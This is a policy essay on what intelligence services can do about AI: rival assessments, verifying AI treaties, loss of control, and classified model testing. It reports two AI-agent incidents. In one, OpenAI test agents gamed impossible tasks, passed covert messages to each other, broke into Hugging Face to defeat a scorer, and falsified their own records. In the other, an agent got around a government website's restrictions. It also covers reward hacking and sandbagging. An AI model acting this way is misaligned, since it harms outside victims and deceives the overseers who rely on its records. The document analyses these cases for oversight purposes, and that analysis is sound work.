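The previous year's American assessment judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030, as Dawn's *China poses top military cyber threat to US* reported. China's public statements support this judgement. Its government published a plan in 2017 to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, so identifying the aim did not require spies. Judging whether the plan will succeed is harder, and the aim is no evidence that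 it will.

An assessment's contents also depend on what its readers have asked for. In the 2025 report, according to Dawn, the services judged that China's military probably planned to use language models to create fake news. Defense One noted that the 2026 report did not cover disinformation. Gabbard said the services had followed the priorities in the President's National Security Strategy. The omission does not mean they judged that the threat had ended, and China may well have continued with its plans.

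Britain's intelligence chiefs have been vaguer still. In her May 2026 speech, Keast-Butler warned of a "narrowing window for the UK and our allies to stay ahead", and KSAT reported that she called China a science and technology superpower. The warning was about "technology and data" in general, according to The Stack's *GCHQ teases blueprint for agentic AI national cyber defense*, though reports often treat it as a statement about AI. The phrase implies that the allies are ahead and that their lead is shrinking, but it doesn't specify how large the lead is or when it might disappear.

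Public tests provide figures that the intelligence services leave out. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, put the gap between open and closed models at roughly four to eight months. The comparisons differ, since some Chinese models are closed and some open models come from elsewhere, but many of the strongest open models are Chinese.

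Both estimates are old by the standards of the field and cover only models that outsiders could test. If American companies hold back their strongest models for longer than Chinese companies do, the true gap is wider than the measured one, but it may be narrower if China has a secret programme. A gap of a given number of months also matters more when progress is fast, because the leader gains more ability in that time.

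For these reasons, a secret judgement is not automatically better than a public one. Epoch and AISI probably know about as much as MI6 does about released models. The services should be able to add something about unreleased models, military use and what Chinese leaders intend. They have said almost nothing publicly on these subjects, so outsiders cannot tell whether they know more.

### What Chinese officials say about the danger

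China's Ministry of State Security does work that Britain divides between MI5 and MI6. Its public warnings about AI have mostly concerned leaked secrets and false information. In August 2025 it warned on WeChat that false text could "poison" the data that developers use to train models. It has also warned officials against putting confidential material into AI tools. These are usual worries for a counter-intelligence service, and we can infer little from them about whether the ministry takes the risk of losing control of AI seriously.

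China's leader, Xi Jinping, told President Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that their countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). A Western intelligence service would want to know whether he says the same in private, and whether anyone has told Chinese laboratories to slow down or test more as a result.

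The two governments may not mean the same thing by safety. In September a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety boundaries to control the technology, and criticised Anthropic for withholding its most powerful models from China. Eastland reported this in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*, alongside China's agreement to a set of American principles on AI. A government can fear losing control of AI and still suspect that its rival's safety proposals are meant to hold it back.

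### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. American analysts knew the Soviet Union could build such missiles but not how many it was building. In 1958 they judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 missiles of this kind by 1961 or 1962. Politicians and journalists warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

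The missile gap was in America's favour. In September 1961 analysts cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and the real number was even smaller. They cut it mainly because new Corona satellites had photographed much of the Soviet railway network, and missiles that large had to be near railways. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel whom MI6 and the CIA ran together from April 1961, also told them that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was exaggerating.

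By then, Eisenhower's government had sped up its missile programmes under political pressure from people who feared a Soviet lead. Kennedy's government expanded them further. By the mid-1960s the United States had several times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union, which then built up its own force rapidly. The overestimates were not the only cause of the American build-up, since Kennedy's officials continued it after they knew the truth. A programme that has funding, factories and supporters in Congress is hard to cut, even when the original reason for it disappears.

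Similar problems arise in assessing AI programmes. Analysts used what Soviet factories could build to predict what they would build. An analyst who sees a rival's data centre and assumes the rival has a finished frontier model makes the same mistake. Khrushchev had reasons to boast, as AI companies do when they announce a new model. The American air force, which wanted more missiles, consistently gave the highest estimates of Soviet strength. An AI company that wants lighter regulation or cheaper electricity likewise benefits if people believe China is close behind.

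Officials already use estimates of the gap in arguments about policy. Bessent said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. Whether he is right depends partly on how large the lead is and how quickly China could close it. An intelligence service that overstated China's progress would strengthen the case for racing, and one that understated it might persuade ministers that they could safely wait.

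The comparison fails in one important way, because photographs can't show what an AI model can do. Satellites could count missiles on their launch pads, so better photographs settled that argument within a year. For AI, a partial substitute is to test the models that companies release every few months, which anyone can do. If Chinese firms' best released models were consistently a year behind, a claim that China was about to overtake would need good evidence of a secret programme.

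Western services also have a history of estimating rivals' capabilities far too low. The missile gap became famous because the estimate was too high, but it does not show that warnings about rivals are usually exaggerated.

### The Soviet programme that inspectors never saw

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and possession of biological weapons but provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make vaccines and medicines and eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

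Western services had some warning of the Soviet biological weapons programme. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials correctly suspected an accident at a military laboratory but could not prove it, and some respected Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a work trip to Paris. British intelligence officers and scientists questioned him for months. He described a biological weapons programme much larger than they had believed, including work on a form of plague that antibiotics could not treat. Britain and the United States confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 a joint team visited some of the sites. Their hosts obstructed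 them and denied everything. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme in 1992. Later that year Ken Alibek, another senior Biopreparat scientist, left for the United States and confirmed Pasechnik's account.

This is the strongest historical case for a service like MI6 having a role in AI agreements. Satellites had photographed many of the buildings but could not show whether a fermentation tank held a vaccine or a weapon. Similarly, they cannot show whether a data centre is training a banned model or running a shopping website. One man who had worked inside could say what the tanks were for, and scientists who understood his work could check his answers against what they already knew.

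The case also shows the risk of relying on defectors. The treaty had been in force for 14 years before Pasechnik came forward, and he approached Britain on his own initiative. If he had stayed at home, the programme might have remained hidden for longer. Governments also have to check what defectors tell them, as the Iraq assessments later showed.

A large secret AI programme should be harder to hide than a biological one. A frontier AI laboratory needs thousands of chips that few factories can make, while a biological laboratory uses equipment that any drug company can buy. AI researchers also move between companies, and many expect to publish. The Soviet Union could stop its scientists from travelling and seal off whole towns, but China would lose much more by doing that to engineers whose companies compete around the world.

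Better training methods could reduce these differences. If 3,600 chips eventually do the work of 100,000, a secret AI programme would begin to resemble Biopreparat, with modest buildings, an innocent explanation and nothing unusual in satellite images. Biopreparat would then be a more useful comparison than the missile gap, and human sources would matter more than satellites.

### How governments checked arms treaties

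The first Soviet-American agreements to limit nuclear arms, signed in 1972, relied on each side's own surveillance to check compliance. The treaties used the phrase "national technical means" to cover satellites, radar and the interception of signals. Each country promised not to interfere with the other's systems or deliberately conceal its own weapons, which in effect allowed the other to spy on it from a distance.

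This worked reasonably well because the agreements limited things that satellites could see, such as missile silos. In 1983 an American satellite found a large radar station under construction near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty on missile defences did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the violation for years before admitting it in 1989, and ending it took diplomacy and a change of Soviet policy.

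Later agreements covered smaller objects and needed on-site inspectors. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors lived near a factory in Utah and American inspectors lived near one at Votkinsk to check what left the factories. The biological weapons treaty had no inspectors and satellites were not useful for checking compliance, and the Soviet Union exploited that.

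Governments negotiating these treaties often chose limits they could check over limits that would have reduced the danger most directly. They counted launchers because warheads were too easy to hide. Negotiators of AI agreements may likewise have to limit chips or electricity rather than the model abilities that people fear.

### Proposals for limits on AI training

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements begin with chips, because chips are scarce, physical and hard to make. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need. A state can use satellites, energy data, customs and financial records, and whistleblowers without the other state's consent, but it needs consent to inspect data centres, chip factories and AI companies. Other methods require special hardware, such as chips that report their own location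 or activity.

| Check | Does it need consent? | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and energy data | No | Large sites and their rough power use | What the chips are doing, and small sites |
| Customs and financial records | No | Many purchases of chips | Smuggled and domestic chips |
| Human sources and whistleblowers | No | Hidden sites, purposes and orders | Anything that no willing person knows |
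| Visits to data centres | Yes | The number and type of chips | Sites the state has not declared |
| Records kept by chips | Yes, with suitable hardware | What those chips have been training | Chips that keep no honest records |

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out how chip records could reveal a forbidden training run. Each chip would occasionally save a copy of the model weights it was training, and the company would keep a record of its code, data and settings. Inspectors would choose some chips at random, compare the saved copies with the company's record, and repeat small parts of the training to see whether they got the same result. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody could build up an unrecorded supply.

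Random selection makes chip inspections more practical because inspectors don't need to examine the whole building. Suppose a company uses 3,600 of the 100,000 chips at a site for a forbidden run. An inspector who picks one chip at random has a 3.6 per cent chance of choosing one of them. Checking 20 chips raises the chance of finding at least one to about 52 per cent, and checking 100 raises it to about 97 per cent.

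The calculation assumes that the saved copies have not been falsified, that the company cannot predict which chips the inspector will choose, and that the inspector can tell a forbidden run from a permitted one. It also assumes that the chips are at a site the state has declared. If the same 3,600 chips are in a secret building elsewhere, the inspector has no chance of finding them however many declared chips he examines, and an intelligence service has to find the building instead.

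Surveillance from a distance will produce false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 data centres are large enough to matter and one breaks the agreement. A method that flags 95 per cent of violators and 2 per cent of innocent sites would flag about ten innocent sites and probably the guilty one. The chance that a given flagged site is guilty would be about 9 per cent. No government could sensibly accuse another on that evidence alone, so an agreement needs some way to resolve suspicions, such as a visit at short notice.

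Combining verification methods makes cheating harder, because a state has to defeat all of them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) proposed six largely independent layers, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and whistleblower protection programmes. They thought states could eventually use these layers to verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI, but much of the technology still needs development.

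States have good reasons to refuse inspectors, who might learn a company's training methods or help someone steal its model weights while examining its chips. The fear of spying is realistic, since newspapers reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. MI6 and GCHQ could help find undeclared sites and pass their suspicions to inspectors, but if they also used the inspectors as cover, other countries would have a strong reason to keep inspectors out.

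### What the US-China dialogue would need

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. They reached no formal agreement on AI, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, although American officials had announced plans for a line on which each side could report AI incidents. The White House also said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, as reported by Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI generally.

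An incident channel is the easiest of these plans to carry out, because neither country has to limit its AI programme, but each government must know about accidents in its own country. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, pointed out that no American federal law specifically required AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The US government might therefore not hear about an accident, and so be unable to warn China. China has wider powers over its companies, but several ministries and agencies share responsibility for supervising AI, and Lee and Hedlin thought it would need to coordinate all of them, including the security services.

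The line also needs staff, and public statements had not specified who they would be or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If China warned that a model had escaped from a laboratory and was attacking foreign banks, American officials would have to decide within hours whether the warning described a real accident, covered for a deliberate attack or was mistaken. They would want intercepted communications, technical evidence from the banks and anything a human source knew. The line gives intelligence services another claim to assess, and it may be more useful if they can check that claim quickly.

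The November meeting in Shenzhen produced a broader promise that would be harder to check. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Until the two governments define those guardrails, no one can determine whether either has kept the promise.

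Bessent described a more specific agreement, that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI. In the same interview, he described it once as covering "any military decisions" that the technology made and once as covering only major military operations. The difference could determine whether a drone may choose its own target. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included the agreement, so there is no text to settle which scope applies.

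Compliance with even a clearly worded agreement would be very difficult to verify. Satellite images cannot show whether an officer approved a strike, and an inspector who saw that a system required approval could not be sure that commanders would keep the requirement during a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under pressure might come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An officer who approves every suggestion in two seconds would satisfy Bessent's wording. Intercepted orders or a source in the command system might show how an army really used its AI, but a service could seldom reveal that evidence without losing its access to more.

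The talks can still be useful. States sometimes agree on a rule they cannot verify because each would follow it anyway, and neither government has an obvious interest in letting software start a war. Before the present talks began, Keast-Butler (2024), in *CYBERUK 2024*, argued for similarly limited cooperation. The speech called China the "epoch-defining challenge", but said Britain wanted to engage with it on AI safety and that it mattered that China had signed the declaration at Bletchley. If a rule required one side to give up an advantage, however, each side would need strong evidence that the other was complying.

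### What Britain's G20 plan would need

Britain will lead the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Burnham told the United Nations in September 2026 that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026). He plans for leaders to agree to a "Manchester Compact" when they meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027.

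The plan is based on four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office set out in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

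Some aims of an AI agreement would be much easier to check than others. A government could compare a company's incident reports with what victims, customers and intelligence services had seen. Independent experts could do their work if the law gave them access to models, records and staff. Human control is much harder to check because nobody has a reliable test for it. AISI told Burnham that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Inspectors could not certify public confidence, which is a political aim.

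The word "independent" also leaves open whom the experts would work for. Burnham has offered AISI's help to other countries. The offer is reasonable, since AISI has an annual budget of nearly $90 million, compared with about $15 million for its American counterpart, according to Lee and Hedlin. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American figure at about $10 million. Lee and Hedlin found no central Chinese body with the same job.

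But AISI works closely with MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, and contributes to AITAC. This helps Britain's own assessments but would seriously handicap AISI as an international inspector, because a Chinese company would have to assume that anything it showed AISI might reach British intelligence. A new international body could employ scientists from several countries and keep its records apart from any national service, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. It would still depend on governments to tell it about undeclared sites.

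In September 2026 all G20 members, including Britain, China and Russia, endorsed the US-drafted Carolina Principles. Eastland reported that these non-binding guidelines call for governments to regulate AI sector by sector and avoid creating new bodies to govern it. Trump said in Shenzhen that he would not allow strong regulations to control the technology, according to BigGo Finance. Britain could try to fit its checks into existing institutions, but any plan for international inspectors would contradict the principles it has endorsed.

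Enikos, relaying Politico, reported that some British officials envisage starting with technical standards that companies could largely police themselves and seeking a formal agreement later. They reportedly expect the United States, China or both to resist the formal agreement. AISI is due to publish its proposed standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026.

Starting with standards makes sense because inspectors need something definite to measure. But the companies and countries most willing to follow voluntary standards are probably not the ones that others worry about. According to Enikos, Burnham himself told MPs that November 2027 would be too late for a first agreement on safeguards. Yet detailed negotiations may not begin until early 2027.

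British intelligence officials were among those who convinced Burnham that AI mattered, according to the same report. Their next task would be to tell ministers, before Britain asks others to accept a limit, how likely they would be to detect a breach, how long it would take and how much harm a cheat could do in the meantime. A limit on 100,000-chip training runs could be checked fairly well today, but the same limit on the computing that a state might need in two years could not. The services could help negotiators by telling them, before they write the text, which of these the services are being asked to monitor.

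## AI systems that act outside human control

When a threat comes from hackers, terrorists or a rival government, an intelligence service can try to recruit, eavesdrop on or deter the people involved. If an AI system escapes human control, there may be no one behind the threat. That makes it harder for analysts to assess, because they begin by asking who would want to cause harm.

The usual explanation for how AI systems could act outside human control is the alignment problem, the difficulty of making a system pursue what its developers intend. Developers train models partly by rewarding good results, which they need some way to measure. A model rewarded for passing software tests may learn to write good software or to tamper with the tests, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI acknowledged in its August 2026 incident report that reward hacking occurs in all current frontier models.

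In a briefing for a January 2026 debate, the House of Lords Library described two ways of losing control of AI systems. In passive loss of control, people stop supervising a system properly because its decisions are too fast or complex to follow, because they trust it too much, or because competitors are automating the same work. In active loss of control, the system undermines its supervisors, for example by hiding information or deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Somebody may have designed the system to resist control, in which case an intelligence service has a person to investigate, but the system may also resist because its training went wrong.

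At the time of the briefing, experts agreed that AI systems could not yet undermine human control, though some systems had shown rudimentary versions of the abilities they would need. Experts disagreed about when, if ever, AI systems that undermine human control would become a significant risk.

### What MI5 said in 2025 and 2026

In his annual speech in October 2025, McCallum said MI5 needed to examine "potential future risks from non-human, autonomous AI systems" that might evade human control, according to The Independent's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control AI*. He added that he was a technology optimist and was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios". AI might never "mean" to harm anyone, he said, but it would be "reckless" to ignore the possibility that it would cause harm. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, then cited the warning in a question to ministers,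 which led to the January debate.

A year later McCallum called the prospect of facing an actor smarter than people "genuinely novel". He said it deserved the serious attention it was getting, "including in MI5", according to LBC.

The change was mostly in emphasis. In 2025 he described the risk as something to explore for the future, and in 2026 as something his staff were already working on. He also began to speak of an "actor", a word that services normally use for people and states. But he still called the risks potential and gave no probability, and the novelty of a risk is not evidence that it is likely. His focus also moved from systems that evade control to systems that out-think people. Two incidents between the speeches showed that a system can evade control without out-thinking people.

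OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into another company, and Australia's prime minister disclosed in September that one had entered a government website. McCallum is not reported to have named either case. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, on the day McCallum spoke, OpenAI told a committee of MPs that more such incidents might come to light.

### The Hugging Face breach

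Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was using tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could hack. Agents are copies of a model that carry out long tasks with software tools. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to each other.

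The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which tests AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research, another research organisation. The test unintentionally included impossible tasks, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they entered parts of its live systems and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI.

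OpenAI said the agents were trying to find or steal the answers to their tasks, and Fortune (2026) had given the same explanation in July. METR concluded instead that the attack was probably meant mainly to find out how an automated scorer worked. The agents had worked out how to produce the right answers within hours of setting up their message board, but they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained by cheating. METR's explanation is more convincing because it accounts for why agents that already had the answers kept going.

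The agents broke into another company to get around a check they expected, but OpenAI had never switched it on. They could have got perfect scores by submitting the answers they already had.

METR also read the agents' written reasoning, in which agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because it might help the group cheat. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others. About 7 per cent of the agents METR studied falsified parts of their own records, and the cases it found were all small in scale. Where agents gave a reason for tampering, it was to fool the scorer, and METR found no case in which the stated aim was to deceive people.

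The evidence has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope of their work and could remove confidential material before publication. They had so much text to examine that they relied heavily on AI tools they described as often unreliable. They did not investigate how training produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

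Whether this was a loss of control depends on what counts as being able to stop a system. OpenAI could shut the agents down, and did so once it understood what was happening, but it had missed several chances to notice earlier. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over an internal system. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing two days later. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not link it to its own agents until 20 July, after investigating an alert about other activity.

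OpenAI therefore lost control of the agents for days, though it could still regain it. The incident had elements of both routes in the Lords briefing, since staff failed to supervise the agents properly and some agents falsified the records that a supervisor would need.

### Whether an AI system can have intent

The agents found several ways to pursue a goal and adapted when something blocked them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it makes sense to attribute beliefs and desires to a system when doing so is a good way to predict its behaviour. By that standard, the agents intended to get past the scorer, because an analyst who assumed this would have predicted their behaviour better than one who thought of them as a faulty program.

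A model learns to write from human text, so an agent that writes "OH MY GOD!" on finding the message board may not have felt anything. Its written reasoning may also be an incomplete account of what produced its behaviour. The agents showed no hostility towards Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, an employee who helped write the company's technical report on the breach, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune.

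An intelligence service can do much of its work without settling whether an AI system intends its actions. The AI agents' goal, capability and opportunity were together enough to cause harm. The harder problem is that a service's usual methods work differently on AI agents.

Intercepting the AI agents' messages would have been extremely informative, because the agents wrote down their plans in thousands of them. But the messages were on OpenAI's computers, where the company could read them without an intelligence service's help. A service could not recruit one of the agents as an informant, though it could hear from an employee who was worried about what they were doing. Deterrence worked badly on the agents, because when they expected a check on cheating, many looked for ways to defeat it and few gave up cheating. Governments can still deter the company's managers, who have money and reputations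 to lose.

The danger from an AI system may be easier to estimate than the danger from a person, because testers can run the same model thousands of times. After the breach, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised computer systems during this type of test. It found the rate could fall by more than a factor of 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software.

Even a low rate of break-outs can matter when a company runs many agents. In an invented example, a company starts 20,000 runs, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a break-out. It should expect two break-outs on average, and the chance of at least one is about 86 per cent. If safeguards make each break-out 100 times less likely, the chance of at least one falls to about 2 per cent. This calculation assumes that the runs are independent, which was not the case at OpenAI, where one agent's discovery drew in hundreds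 of others.

OpenAI called the breach an "outlier scenario" that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. One of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot. These views are easier to reconcile given that an event that is rare in any one run can still be likely at a company that starts tens of thousands of runs.

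A government working out who was behind an intrusion needs to know whether a person ordered it, and this may not be clear. If OpenAI's agents had entered a Chinese ministry, Chinese investigators might have traced the activity to an American company and suspected the American government. China's security minister has already described leading American models as a direct risk, according to Realtid's *AI tog hackade myndighet*. Evidence that nobody ordered the intrusion could prevent a serious mistake, and gathering such evidence is ordinary intelligence work.

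### The Australian Medicare case

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending reached a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the site blocked some of its requests, the agent worked around the restrictions. It read non-public files and wrote others to an internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. Investigators were also examining whether agents had affected three other government systems.

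The known damage was small. The site held overall figures on health spending, and neither OpenAI nor the Australian government found evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Realtid reported that the government did not consider the files particularly sensitive and has since published them. But *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) described the incident as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, and the government learned of it very late.

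| | Hugging Face | Medicare website |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gained access | 11 July | June |
| Victim cut off or detected the intrusion | By 13 July | Missed it |
| OpenAI linked it to its agents | 20 July | August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learned of it | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 23 September, from the prime minister |

OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion during a wider review prompted partly by the Hugging Face breach. It then took at least ten days, and possibly forty, to tell the Australian government. It emailed a public address, which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese blamed for a further five-day delay before the responsible minister heard. Services Australia, which runs the website, informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's counterpart to GCHQ, on 15 September. That was almost 13 weeks after the intrusion, if the agent entered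 on 18 June, as Kıbrıs Genç TV's *OpenAI Avustralya hükümetinin web sitesini hackledi* reported.

OpenAI should have been the first to find out, because it had records of what its agent did. Services Australia could also have noticed, since the agent was on its server. An intelligence service would normally find out third, unless it was already monitoring that website. Once OpenAI knew, it should have told Services Australia and the directorate at the same time. Services Australia needed to secure its server and the directorate could check whether other agencies had the same problem, and neither had any reason to wait for OpenAI to finish its review.

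The directorate led the technical investigation, and Albanese announced a task force under his own office. According to Realtid, it would consider whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI with a crime and why Australia's security agencies had missed the intrusion. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later described emails and text messages that revealed delays and worries inside the government.

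In Britain, the NCSC would probably carry out the technical investigation. MI5 would be more involved if investigators suspected a foreign state or someone inside the agency. MI6 would have little to do with an accident at an American company that had admitted responsibility.

### The case for involving the services

One of the three premises behind giving intelligence services a lead role is that national security covers any sufficiently serious source of harm, whether or not a person intends it. McCallum's speeches fit this view, and the law governing MI5 allows it. But a danger must also be of a kind that the services are good at handling. Floods and epidemics can kill thousands of people, and that doesn't make managing them a job for intelligence services.

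That makes the second premise, that the services can detect intrusions and act quickly, more important. GCHQ and the NCSC have that skill, but the two known cases are poor evidence that they or their allies would notice a rogue AI system first. Hugging Face cut off the agents itself, and no intelligence service has been publicly credited with discovering them. Australia's government systems did not detect the Medicare intrusion at all.

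A national cyber centre's speed helps only if somebody alerts it. On 11 July, the agents took about 11 hours to go from their first serious success against Hugging Face to spreading through its systems. A centre with staff on duty all night might have helped to contain the spread and could have warned other companies, but an email to a public mailbox would not have reached them in time.

The third premise, that nobody else has a standing duty to respond, is partly true in Britain. AISI has one team that designs ways to stop AI systems from undermining human control and another that funds research on alignment. Since 2023 the technology department has also had a Central AI Risk Function, which works with AISI to coordinate efforts to reduce AI risks. These bodies can study and prepare for dangers, but they are not emergency services. The NCSC already helps victims of serious cyber attacks,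 who need much the same help whether the intruder is a criminal or an AI agent.

The premises make a good case for the NCSC and a modest one for MI5. They give much less support to a lead role for MI6, because its human agents and foreign contacts would not have helped close the weaknesses that OpenAI's AI agents used.

### The case for engineers and regulators

The opposing view is that loss of control is a problem of engineering and regulation. The Hugging Face breach strongly supports this view. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks, let them use a shared system that they could break out of, and failed to act properly on warnings. It has since promised tighter network controls, closer monitoring of agents' reasoning, changes to training and better incident handling, none of which requires an intelligence service.

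Finding the cause also requires specialists. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether a developer's planned fixes would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months and would need deep access to the company. Intelligence officers have no particular advantage in that work, and a company may be less willing to open its systems to them than to researchers.

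Regulators could also reduce the harm from future failures. The Centre for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has proposed keeping autonomous AI out of critical services such as energy and water. It has also proposed making cloud companies liable for escaped AI systems running on their computers, which would give the companies a reason to look for such systems. According to Realtid, Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who studies existential risk at Cambridge, thinks politicians should apply existing laws against hacking before they write new ones.

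But this approach relies heavily on developers to notice failures and admit them. OpenAI published a long account of the Hugging Face breach, but it discovered its own role only through the victim's announcement and an unrelated alert. A British regulator would also have little power over a laboratory abroad, and none over criminals who had stolen a model.

### Dividing the work before and after an incident

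A natural compromise is to divide the work by stage. Developers, AISI and regulators would try to prevent incidents, and the security services would respond when prevention failed. Countries divide fire safety similarly between building inspectors and fire brigades. Each group would do what it does best, and the services would not need expertise in training AI models.

But the two stages overlap in practice. On 19 July, six days after Hugging Face shut the agents out, a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of an internal system. Only OpenAI's engineers could remove that material safely, and they had to prevent new failures while investigators were working out what had happened in the first one.

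Someone also has to decide when the second stage begins. The British government commissioned the research organisation RAND to study how to prepare for such emergencies. In July 2025 RAND recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control, with criteria for detecting it. It also recommended that developers decide in advance how to escalate and contain an incident. The House of Lords Library summarised this advice six months before the Hugging Face breach.

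One simple rule would be to call the national cyber authorities as soon as an AI system enters somebody else's computers or accounts without permission. OpenAI's own investigation found that on 26 May its agents used other people's Hugging Face accounts after finding the login details online. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity was connected to the July breach. Even so, if its staff had recognised what the agents were doing and followed such a rule, American officials could have begun asking questions more than six weeks before the breach.

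The rule would work only where developers were willing to follow it. A laboratory in a secretive country might hide an accident from its own government, or the government might hide it from everyone else. Foreign victims would then see an intrusion and have to guess whether it was deliberate. MI6 could contribute most in such cases, because a source inside the laboratory or the government might know whether anyone had ordered it.

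## Help for model testers and protection for AI laboratories

Intelligence services can also help before anything goes wrong. People with access to secrets can tell testers whether a model's answer about a weapon is dangerous, and counter-intelligence officers can help AI laboratories keep out spies and thieves. Both jobs bring the services close to companies whose products they want to use.

### Testing a model against secret facts

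Suppose a civilian tester asks a model how to design a nuclear weapon and gets a confident-sounding three-page answer. A physicist could check the parts that textbooks cover. But the details that separate a working design from a plausible one are secret, so the tester cannot tell whether the model has revealed something dangerous or made it up. Under American law, information about nuclear weapon design is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, so a company that ran such tests alone could create classified material on its office computers.

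The British government made a general version of this argument when it founded AISI. Its paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* says that only governments can run evaluations on national security issues, because such evaluations need "access to very sensitive knowledge".

The argument is stronger for nuclear weapons than for biological ones. Scientists have published much of the knowledge relevant to a biological weapon, so an experienced virologist without a security clearance can judge many of a model's answers. Secret knowledge could still help in some cases, because officials who know what defectors said about Soviet methods, or where a terrorist group's attempt failed, can tell testers which questions matter most.

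### How the American nuclear test ran

The best-documented classified test is American. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic supplied the model, and NNSA specialists red-teamed it, meaning they tried to get dangerous information out of it. They did this in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model.

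Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a safeguard that NNSA and Anthropic began to build after about a year. NNSA listed signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about power stations or medicine, and kept the list's classification low enough for Anthropic's staff to read it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

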